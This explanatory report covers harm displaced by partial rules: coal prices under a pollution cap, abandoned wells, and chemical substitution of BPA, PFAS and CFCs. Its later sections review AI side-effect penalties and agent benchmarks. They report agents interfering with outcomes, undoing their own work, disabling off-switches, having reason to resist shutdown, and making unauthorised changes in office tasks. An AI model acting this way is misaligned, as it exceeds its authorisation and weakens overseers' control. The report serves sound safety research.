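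Coal prices for immediate delivery, called spot prices, were indeed about 9 per cent lower in 1990–1992 than in the previous three years, after adjusting for quality, transport and other factors. The discount on high-sulphur coal also grew by about 40 per cent. Di Maria and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the theory, but they had no comparison group for prices. Plants were also starting to prefer cleaner coal, which could have widened the discount without any mine rushing to sell. Prices then recovered in 1993 and 1994, just before the deadline, possibly because of a long miners' strike.

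Di Maria and colleagues compared coal purchases at plants that the cap would cover in 1995 with purchases at other coal plants in the same states, and found no significant increase at the covered plants in any year. The margin of error allows for a rise of 10 to 15 per cent in 1991 and 1992, but little or none by 1994. The comparison would have missed an increase that cheap coal caused at every plant, but purchases at the other plants did not jump either. The covered plants also did not switch to dirtier coal, and the coal they bought on the spot market became slightly cleaner.

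The exception was covered plants that bought more than 40 per cent of their coal on the spot market, which increased their purchases by roughly 14 to 17 per cent relative to other covered plants. Reverse causation could explain part of this increase, because a plant that needs extra coal may buy it on the spot market and so cross the 40 per cent line. However, the result was similar when the authors classified plants by their purchases over the whole period. The data record deliveries rather than coal burned, so some of the extra coal may have been stockpiled.

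Most plants could do little to benefit from lower prices, because they bought coal under contracts averaging about ten years and many already ran close to full capacity. The finding is therefore somewhat reassuring about climate rules for similar power plants, but much less so about fuels that buyers can easily trade and burn in larger quantities. In a follow-up, *Going Full Circle*, Di Maria and colleagues describe the literature on the paradox as mostly stylised theory, so their mixed result matters more than a single study's normally would.

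### Who is absent, and who is still measuring

| Harm | Who may be gone when it arrives | Measurement at that point | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution from exempt power plants | Nobody, since the owner and the exemption both remain | Good for large plants | Fairly strong that plants last longer, weak on total harm |
| Leaks from abandoned wells | The driller | States count known wells, but many old ones are missing | Strong for the Texas bond rule, suggestive for sales of wells |
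| Carbon released by forest fires | The buyer, who has already used the credit | Projects report losses, with outside checks | Clear that carbon burned, little on owners' incentives |
| Coal burned before a cap | Nobody, though the mine expects to lose customers | Good, from monthly deliveries | No overall increase, with a rise at one group of plants |

Only the driller escapes the cost by going out of business. A bond suits oil wells because it secures the money while the driller still has some. A buffer pool is meant to do the same for forests, but its contributions are too small and hardly depend on the risk. A bond would do little about exempt power plants, because their owners can usually pay. Congress could have set a date for the exemption to end rather than trusting that the plants would close by themselves.

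Most of these studies depended on good records, so they probably leave out the worst cases. Boomhower could link abandoned wells to the firms that had left them because Texas licensed its drillers every year. Mother Jones reports an EPA estimate of 3.9 million abandoned oil and gas wells across the United States, 2.2 million of them unplugged. Where no record of the driller survives, researchers can't estimate what a bond might have changed.

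## Case histories of banned chemicals and their replacements

Replacing a banned chemical with an unlisted one may leave less evidence than abandoning an oil well. An inspector could still find the well, but laboratories mostly test for substances they already have reason to worry about. The new substance also may not be on any register, whereas a steelworks that moves metal from its chimney to the river still reports the same metal.

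Halleux (2026), in *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes "regrettable substitution" as replacing a hazardous chemical with one that may pose similar or greater risks. *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* uses the term more narrowly, for replacements that nobody had assessed for toxicity and that later proved toxic. Most of the evidence comes from toxicology and the history of particular chemicals, so it is much better at showing that a given replacement is hazardous than at showing how often replacements are.

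### Why the replacement is often a close relative

The feature that makes a chemical useful to a company is often the one that makes it harmful. Bisphenol A (BPA) has two phenol groups, which let manufacturers link it into hard plastics and resins but also help it bind to the body's oestrogen receptors. Bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF) have the same two groups with a different bridge between them, so they can do many of the same jobs and can disturb hormones in a similar way.

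A rule that names only BPA makes only BPA more expensive to use. A chemically similar substitute usually requires the fewest changes to the product and factory, so it is often the cheapest way to comply. It may also look safer simply because fewer people have studied it. European law is supposed to prevent this by requiring safety data before a chemical goes on sale. But for fluorinated chemicals that principle has largely remained theoretical, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026).

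### From bisphenol A to bisphenols S and F

Chemists reported in 1936 that BPA acts like oestrogen, but it still became a standard ingredient of polycarbonate plastic and of the linings of food cans. The EU banned it from polycarbonate baby bottles in 2011 and extended the ban in 2018 to young children's drinking cups and to coatings on baby-food packaging. Many manufacturers switched to BPS or BPF and labelled their products "BPA-free". *Bisphenol S and F*, a systematic review, mentions paper products with that label that contain BPS.

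Nobody had shown that BPA's substitutes were safer. BPS already had EU authorisation for use in food plastics, but in 2020 the European Food Safety Authority still recommended collecting data on how much of it got into food. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* describes a review of 32 studies in which BPF had on average 1.07 times the oestrogenic potency of BPA, and BPS 0.32 times. These figures come largely from laboratory tests of how chemicals act on hormone receptors, which don't measure harm to people. The EU has since classified BPS as toxic to reproduction.

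The same article reports a study of urine samples from the American national health survey of 2013–2014. The study found BPA in 96 per cent of samples, and its substitutes BPS and BPF in 89 and 67 per cent. A typical adult had about 1.2 micrograms of BPA per litre and a little under 0.4 of each substitute. Ten years earlier, the typical BPA level had been about 2.6 micrograms per litre.

We can use these numbers to estimate a very rough leakage rate. BPA fell by about 1.4 micrograms per litre, while the substitutes, weighted by potency, added the equivalent of about 0.5 micrograms of BPA per litre, or 35 per cent of the fall. This assumes that the substitutes were absent before and that rules caused all of the change, and neither is likely. BPF also forms naturally in mustard, and American federal rules restricted BPA in only a few baby products. Consumer pressure probably did more than those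 rules. The estimate also covers only oestrogenic effects, and urine levels depend on how quickly the body gets rid of each chemical.

Scientists still disagree about how dangerous BPA itself is. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2, mainly because of effects on the immune system. Germany's risk assessment institute proposed 200 instead. Experts differ a thousandfold on BPA even after decades of research, so a precise comparison with BPS or BPF is probably not possible.

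### From PFOA and PFOS to GenX and PFBS

PFAS, or "forever chemicals", are a family of thousands of substances with very strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. These bonds help PFAS withstand heat and repel grease, but they also stop most of them from breaking down fully in the environment. Two of the most widely used were PFOS, found in stain repellents and firefighting foam, and PFOA, used to make non-stick coatings.

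The manufacturer 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, and in 2006 the US EPA persuaded eight companies to aim to eliminate PFOA by 2015. The Stockholm Convention, an international treaty, added PFOS to its list of controlled chemicals in 2009 and PFOA in 2019. In the meantime, companies had adopted related chemicals with shorter carbon chains. Halleux identifies PFBS as a replacement for PFOS, and GenX as a replacement for PFOA in making fluorinated plastics.

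The replacements had one advantage, which was that they left the body faster. The body takes about five years to get rid of half its PFOS, but only about a month to get rid of half its PFBS. The replacements were still persistent, though. When EPA allowed DuPont to make GenX in 2009, it warned in its order that the substance would persist in the environment and might be toxic, and it required the company to capture 99 per cent of its emissions.

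Researchers measured an average of 631 nanograms of GenX per litre in samples taken in 2013 at a drinking-water intake on the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, downstream of the company's plant. This was more than four times the health goal of 140 nanograms per litre that the state set in 2017, and the water works removed hardly any of it. The phase-out of PFOA can't be blamed for all of this GenX, because the plant had been releasing it since about 1980 as a by-product of another process, which the 2009 order did not cover. The case therefore shows what a partial rule can miss, but it is poor evidence of how much pollution the substitution caused.

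Blood tests are more encouraging. Between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018, typical blood levels in Americans fell by more than 85 per cent for PFOS and more than 70 per cent for PFOA. A study of 344 people in Wilmington who drank water from the Cape Fear River found no GenX in their blood, although researchers took the samples months after the plant had cut its discharges. But nearly all the participants had other fluorinated chemicals from the plant in their blood, which routine surveys did not measure.

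EPA has reversed its assessment of whether GenX is more toxic than PFOA, the chemical it replaced. In 2021, EPA put the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Its figure for PFOA was then 20, so GenX looked nearly seven times as toxic. By 2024, EPA had cut the PFOA figure to 0.03, which made PFOA look a hundred times as toxic as GenX.

### From CFCs to HFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are excellent refrigerants because they are stable, don't burn and are not very toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine destroys ozone. After British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

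Some companies first used HCFCs, which damage ozone less, but the treaty later phased those out too. Others moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so spare the ozone layer. In this case chemists could remove the part of the molecule that damaged ozone and still have a good refrigerant. But the carbon–fluorine bonds remained, and they trap heat. Scientists knew this by about 1990, before HFCs came into wide use.

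CFCs also trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12 warms the climate about 10,000 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, and its main replacement, HFC-134a, about 1,300 times as much. Replacing CFC-12 with the same mass of HFC-134a eliminates the damage to ozone and cuts the warming by 87 per cent, so the leakage rate, measured in warming, is 13 per cent. One widely used estimate is that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol was preventing emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly five times the annual reduction target of the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time.

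But the displaced harm was growing. HFC-134a was almost absent from the air in 1990 and had passed 100 parts per trillion by 2020, as more people bought cars and air conditioners. In 2009, Guus Velders and colleagues projected that HFC emissions could reach the equivalent of 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050.

Governments responded in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. It took effect in 2019 and requires countries that join to cut their use of HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent over the following decades. Scientists expect it to avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. This correction came 29 years after the original treaty, even though the hazard was known, there were fairly few producers and governments could amend the treaty. Still, the ozone layer is recovering, and waiting for a perfect refrigerant in 1987 would have been much worse.

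Some of the refrigerants now replacing HFCs break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a very persistent PFAS that is hard to remove from drinking water. In June 2026 an EU scientific committee recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction. TFA also comes from pesticides, some older HFCs and other chemicals, but the switch to these refrigerants could be another case of displaced harm, this time from the climate to water.

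### Banning a whole class

The obvious response to regrettable substitution is to restrict all closely related chemicals at once. The European Court of Auditors found that restricting a single PFAS in the EU takes five years on average and often leads companies to switch to another PFAS. At five years per batch of ten, restricting the roughly 1,400 PFAS in use would take 700 years.

In January 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed an EU restriction on more than 10,000 PFAS, defined by their chemical structure. According to Halleux, a general ban would begin after 18 months. Most uses without a ready alternative would get an extra 5 or 12 years, depending on how far off a replacement seems.

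The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee backed a restriction on PFAS in March 2026. The agency's socio-economic committee adopted a final opinion on 19 November, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. It supports a ban with specific exceptions, as Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reports. No general ban is in force yet, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) says new legislation is expected in early 2027. The European Commission must propose the text, member states must approve it by a qualified majority, and the Parliament and Council can then object.

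Narrower rules have gone ahead in the meantime. The EU has limited PFAS in food packaging since 12 August 2026, and Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reports that the EU has added a group of long-chain PFAS to its list of persistent pollutants. But the auditors note that the EU has started no new procedures to restrict other PFAS since the five countries made their proposal. A proposed broad rule can thus delay narrower ones that might have passed sooner.

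The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) bans BPA in materials that touch food. It also bans any other bisphenol that the EU has formally classified as having certain serious hazards, unless a new safety assessment supports its use. The ban has applied since 20 July 2026, with longer deadlines for some products, according to Ineris' *Ban on bisphenol A and other bisphenols in materials and articles*. The ban covers BPS. It is expected to extend to BPF, according to Ingredients Network's *Bisphenol A packaging ban brings challenges*.

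This rule is a compromise between banning one molecule and banning the whole family. The regulator doesn't have to write a new ban for each bisphenol, but it still has to classify each one first, and companies can use an unclassified one in the meantime. The rule also covers only food contact. A broader EU plan to ban bisphenols and other groups of chemicals has moved slowly. *Europe's bold chemical safety drive is on ice*, from the environmental campaign group EEB, reports that nearly two-thirds of the plan's 22 files were effectively frozen.

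### What a class ban might remove

The main objection to class rules is that they ban harmless chemicals along with dangerous ones. *An insight into bisphenol A, food exposure and its adverse effects* describes several studies in which a coating made from tetramethyl bisphenol F, a relative of BPA, had little effect on hormones. The review also calls for more research on its safety. A ban on every bisphenol would remove this possible replacement before anyone had finished testing it, and would weaken the incentive to look for others.

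Some products are also hard to replace. The EU still allows BPA in certain filters that remove bacteria and viruses from milk and other foods, because nothing else works at commercial scale. PFAS are used in medical devices, semiconductors and clean energy. Manufacturers argue that the molecules in fluorinated plastics are too large and inert to enter living cells. This argument is reasonable for finished pipes and implants but much weaker for factories, because making such plastics caused PFOA and GenX pollution.

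A rule for a whole class of chemicals covers members nobody has tested, which is easier to justify for PFAS than for bisphenols. Health data exist for fewer than 50 PFAS, so there is little direct evidence that most of the others are toxic. But nearly all PFAS are persistent or break down into something persistent, and if one turns out to be harmful, removing it from groundwater may be impossible. With bisphenols, the concern is mostly hormonal activity, which varies from one member to the next.

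Exceptions can preserve useful products, but they make the rule partial again. The PFAS proposal exempts active ingredients in pesticides and medicines because other laws cover them. Some of those pesticides break down into TFA. The risk committee found that the other laws do not fully address persistent PFAS emissions, and the socio-economic committee found that the five countries behind the proposal had not justified the exemption.

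### Why memorable cases are a poor guide to frequency

None of these histories has a good comparison group. Almost every country banned PFOS, so there is no similar country without a ban to show which chemicals companies would have adopted anyway. Companies also gave up BPA under pressure from customers, and 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS before any country banned it, so it is unclear how much of the rise in substitutes the rules caused. The evidence on CFCs is stronger because scientists can measure each gas in the air and calculate its effects, but they can only estimate how much CFC use there would have been without the treaty.

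The choice of cases can also make harmful replacements seem more common than they are. Suppose companies replace 100 hazardous chemicals, and 20 of the replacements turn out to be harmful. If researchers write about 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the 80 that turned out well, then 18 of the 26 published histories, or 69 per cent, describe a failure, compared with a true rate of 20 per cent.

Few researchers have a reason to write about a replacement that caused no trouble, so published cases can overstate how often substitution goes wrong. Some companies replaced BPA plastics with polypropylene, for instance, which contains no bisphenol, but that attracts far less attention than BPS in a "BPA-free" receipt. (Polypropylene baby bottles have had bad publicity too, for shedding microplastics.) Published cases can also miss harm, because some replacements that look harmless have never been tested.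 To estimate how often substitution goes wrong, researchers would need to list every chemical restricted in a given period, identify what replaced each one, and test all the replacements to the same standard, including the ones nobody complained about.

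## Early experiments and theory on AI agents penalised for side effects

A designer who has to list everything a robot might break faces the same problem as a regulator who bans one bisphenol at a time. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general, which would cover side effects the designer hadn't listed, much as a class ban covers chemicals that nobody has tested. Penalising only externalities would be more precise, since an agent has no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But change is easier to measure, and working out what everyone likes would take a far richer model of other people than any practical system had. They also expected accidental changes to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

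"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes how a penalty for side effects might go wrong. One option it considers is penalising an agent's "empowerment", which measures how precisely its actions control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes hardly counts, because the agent can only press it or not. The penalty might also lead an agent to smash a vase to remove its option to break it later.

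### The impact penalty

Most later proposals have the same form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write roughly as

reward = specified reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The specified reward is what the designer wrote down for the task, such as one point for delivering a box. The baseline is the state of the world used as the reference for judging the agent's impact, and the deviation measures how far the actual world has moved from it. λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of deviation, much like the charge per unit of waste in the factory example.

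The agent ignores the penalty if λ is too low and does nothing if λ is too high. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can fail, because one small reduction may take the agent straight from doing nothing to causing harm.

If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent is penalised for every change, whoever caused it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish away before the customer eats it, which the paper calls interference.

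An inaction baseline avoids that problem by using the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for it. A third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, uses the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, though. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stops acting at any moment, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too.

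### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The deviation could simply be the number of objects that have moved, but that treats a box pushed across the floor the same as a box wedged permanently in a corner. Relative reachability instead measures how many situations the agent can no longer bring about:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already in s, 0 if it can never reach s, and lower the more steps it needs. The formula counts only losses, so the agent is not penalised for making a state easier to reach.

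Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either intact or broken, which makes 1,024 combinations. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach a combination, R is 1 for those the agent can reach and 0 for the rest. Breaking one vase puts half the combinations permanently out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves only one combination, for a deviation of 0.999. The measure therefore distinguishes one broken vase from ten, unlike a simple test of whether the agent can undo its actions. But the first vase adds 0.5 to the deviation and the tenth only 0.001, so an agent that has to break one has little reason to spare the last few. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if we knew the right weights.

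Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra objectives, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty = sum over objectives i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on objective i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that objective as well as possible. To keep the units sensible, the penalty is divided by the total the agent could expect across the objectives after doing nothing. Suppose two extra objectives are each worth 10 if the agent waits. Breaking a vase reduces the first to 0 and, by clearing a path, raises the second to 12. The penalty is 10 + 2 = 12, or 0.6 after dividing by 20. With λ at its default of 0.67, the agent loses about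 0.4 points.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue objectives. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost every objective, and a penalty on losses alone would miss that. The drawback is that the agent is also penalised for improving things.

### A chemical plant that switches to toxic waste

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system receives a reward for output and a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant. Some waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic, but the penalty depends only on mass.

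They give no figures, so these are illustrative. Process A yields 100 units of product and 10 kg of harmless waste. Process B yields 95 units and 2 kg of toxic waste. An idle plant earns zero.

| λ | Process A (100 − 10λ) | Process B (95 − 2λ) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | A |
| 1 | 90 | 93 | B |
| 20 | −100 | 55 | B |
| 50 | −400 | −5 | Shut down |

The agent prefers B for every λ between 0.625 and 47.5, and shuts the plant down at higher values. With no penalty it would have chosen the harmless process, so although the penalty cuts the mass of waste by 80 per cent, it also causes all of the toxic waste.

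A very small λ still gives the right result here, but only because the harmless process happens to be more productive. If the toxic process yielded 100 units and the harmless one 95, the agent would choose the toxic process at every λ up to 50 and shut down above that, so no λ would make it choose the harmless one.

Weighting each kilogram by its toxicity would solve the problem, just as it corrects a leakage rate measured in tonnes. If a kilogram of toxic waste counted 100 times as much as a kilogram of harmless waste, the agent would choose A until λ reached 10 and then stop. But the designer would have to know which wastes are toxic, and a general penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Attainable utility preservation can include such values, because the designer can choose the extra objectives. Lindner and colleagues reply that the designer could specify these objectives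 wrongly too.

A penalty on all change also discourages good side effects. If the agent found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would give it a reason not to use it.

### Harm that appears after the measured step

The stepwise baseline can fail to penalise delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact when the agent lets go. When it hits the ground, it would have broken no matter what the agent did at that last step, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent isn't penalised for it.

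The usual way to catch delayed harm is to use a model of the world to simulate the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state without it, with the agent idle in both. The penalty is based on a comparison of the two futures. If the action causes a vase to break later, only one future contains the broken vase. Turner and colleagues ran their simulations to the ninth step. This cutoff works like a compliance window, because an agent could in principle escape the penalty by causing harm that appears on the twelfth step. Krakovna and colleagues instead count every later step but give distant ones less weight.

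Simulation can penalise an agent for side effects that would never happen. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers jumping. The simulated agent does nothing after take-off, so it can't prepare to land, and the penalty may include the resulting fall.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to leave a house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised as soon as it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulation of what happens next. After that, the broken vase is treated as the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends returning to the baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start and the vase is still intact.

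### Offsetting

But that baseline can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. If the penalty is 1 point a step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase safe. It can avoid further penalties by collecting its 50 points, putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

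Offsetting differs from deferral, which moves harm to a time when nobody measures it. An agent that offsets is still being measured, so it reverses something it has already done to make the world look as if it had never acted. In the vase example, the agent doesn't move any harm and only undoes the benefit of its work.

Some offsetting is good, as when the shopper closes the door. Krakovna and colleagues suggested allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finishing point, and that an agent receiving continuing reward has a reason to resist being switched off. The reward might also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. They would rather stop the agent from undoing the consequences of the task, such as the intact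 vase, and let it undo everything else, but they had no general way to tell which effects belong in which group.

### Results in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, tiny games on a board of squares. In the best-known one, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. If the agent takes the quickest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box is stuck for good. This subtracts 10 points from a score the agent never sees. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it.

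Krakovna and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty that corrected an agent's behaviour in one level could worsen it in two others where the agent had behaved well. They scaled each result so that 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one, and averaged 20 training runs. In the box level, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and both relative reachability and attainable utility raised the score to nearly 1 with every baseline. In the sushi level, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but adding either measure with a starting-state baseline reduced the score to 0. In the level with the vase on the belt, the agent scored 0.98 without a penalty and 0 with some versions of the inaction baseline.

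These scores also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers set each penalty to the strength that gave the best hidden score, which a designer who needs the penalty can't see.

Turner and colleagues tested an agent on five levels, with at most 20 moves in each. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody.

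| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, simulated future | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, one step only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
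| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In the off-switch failure in the third row, the penalty missed a delayed effect. Shutdown came two steps after the start, and an agent that waited one step could still disable the switch at the next. Comparing single steps therefore made disabling it look almost harmless. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250 at their default settings. This isn't deferral, however, because the agent didn't time its action to avoid the penalty.

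The agent used thirty random objectives by default, but five were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate level. This is encouraging because none of the objectives was specifically about crates. However, the penalty was sensitive to λ. Reaching the goal ended the game and stopped the agent from pursuing the other objectives, so finishing was worth only 1 − λ points, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

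In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues gave agents extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. They tested this on puzzles where an agent can trap boxes against walls while collecting coins. Agents without the extra reward trapped every box. Agents using an exact version of the method trapped none in the two-box puzzle, but this version ran out of memory with three boxes. Agents using an approximate version trapped an average of about 0.5 boxes out of two and 1.0 out of three.

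### Results in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a much larger test, SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns are often in the way, and disturbing them is the side effect. Some levels have "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

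They tested a crude penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels without spawners it worked moderately well. With λ at 1, damage to green patterns fell from 0.27 to 0.19 of the maximum in the removal task and from 0.35 to 0.21 in the creation task, while the agent completed about 6 percentage points less of each task. The same penalty did badly in the removal task with spawners:

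| λ | Share of task completed | Steps taken | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agent without a penalty had hardly touched the yellow patterns. At a λ of 0.5, the agent destroyed nearly all of them for a small gain in green.

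This is interference, as with the sushi. It resembles displacement, but the penalty covered yellow cells as well as green ones. The problem was that the baseline was the starting state, so every cell the spawners produced counted as a change, and the agent spent most of the game clearing them away. In the creation task with spawners, yellow side effects barely changed until λ was so high that the agent had almost stopped working.

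Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. They used only one extra objective, which a neural network generated from screens it had seen during random play. They trained each agent for five or six million steps and compared it with an agent trained without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
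|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

This is the best early evidence that a general penalty can work without a list of what to protect. In the levels with spawners, the general penalty cut side effects by more than half, while a starting-state penalty usually left the agent with no reward.

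The size of the effect is less certain. In a second set of runs on the easy levels, the penalised agent's side effects were just over half those of the unpenalised agent, rather than 28 per cent, and results varied with which levels were randomly generated. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on. Four or eight extra objectives gave worse results than one, the opposite of what the gridworlds had suggested, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

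According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), the SafeLife benchmark averages the state of the board over a series of steps after the game has ended, because a small disturbance can grow long afterwards. An agent therefore can't improve its score just by leaving a pattern that collapses one step after the game ends.

### What toy worlds can and cannot show

In a toy world, a researcher can run the same level again without the agent and see exactly what would have happened, which an economist studying a power plant can't do. When researchers change only the baseline and the agent starts to steal sushi, that is very good evidence that the baseline is responsible.

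But these experiments are poor tests of displacement. Most gridworld levels contain only one possible side effect, so harm cannot shift to another. SafeLife has more, but Turner and colleagues scored only the green cells, so their results would not have shown any extra damage to yellow ones. The clearest example of a penalty that swaps one harm for another, the chemical plant, is still a thought experiment.

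Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested for a wider range of harms. They modelled an agent whose designer reveals the true objective only later, and showed mathematically that it should balance its current reward against its ability to pursue many possible objectives. They then switched the agent to each of 1,000 random objectives after ten steps. In the crate level, the penalised agent did better than an unpenalised one on 78 per cent of the objectives. In the level with the person, it did better on only 49 per cent, so avoiding the one harm the researchers had in mind did little to preserve its ability to pursue other objectives. They also described the choice of baseline as "more of an art than a science".

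The experiments are also limited in scale. The gridworlds have dozens of states and SafeLife has billions, but in both the agent acts on a board whose rules the researchers wrote. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because they require a view of the whole state of the world, which an agent working on the open internet doesn't have.

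Later papers reuse these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but aims to penalise only harmful changes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and raise or lower λ according to how often the agent causes harm. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the box level to test whether agents can discover dangers from experience. The unsafe route in that level earns 45 visible points, against 43 for the safe one, but only 35 on the hidden score. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested finished language-model agents for side effects rather than penalising side effects in training.

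## Recent tests of language models under rules and restrictions

To test for displacement, researchers have to run the same agent with and without a restriction, and measure harms the restriction doesn't cover. Studies from 2025 and 2026 rarely do both. Most of them test language models, which are AI systems trained on text. These models work as agents when developers let them send emails, browse websites or edit files.

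### Unauthorised actions in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks the agent's actions. If the user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and it cancels the whole series, the program records an unauthorised change, even though the requested meeting was cancelled.

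Each of eleven models attempted every task once, and they made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included unauthorised changes, and a test that checked only for task completion would have passed them all. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models met the goal about equally often.

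About three-quarters of the runs behind the 12.8 per cent came from 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding Alice's email when Alice has sent two with the same subject. The agent should ask which email the user means, so any change it makes before asking counts as unauthorised. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program marks the goal as met whatever the agent does. Without the ambiguous tasks, the figure falls to 4.1 per cent. Both figures measure breaches of permission rather than harm, since an agent that guesses between two emails will sometimes forward the right one.

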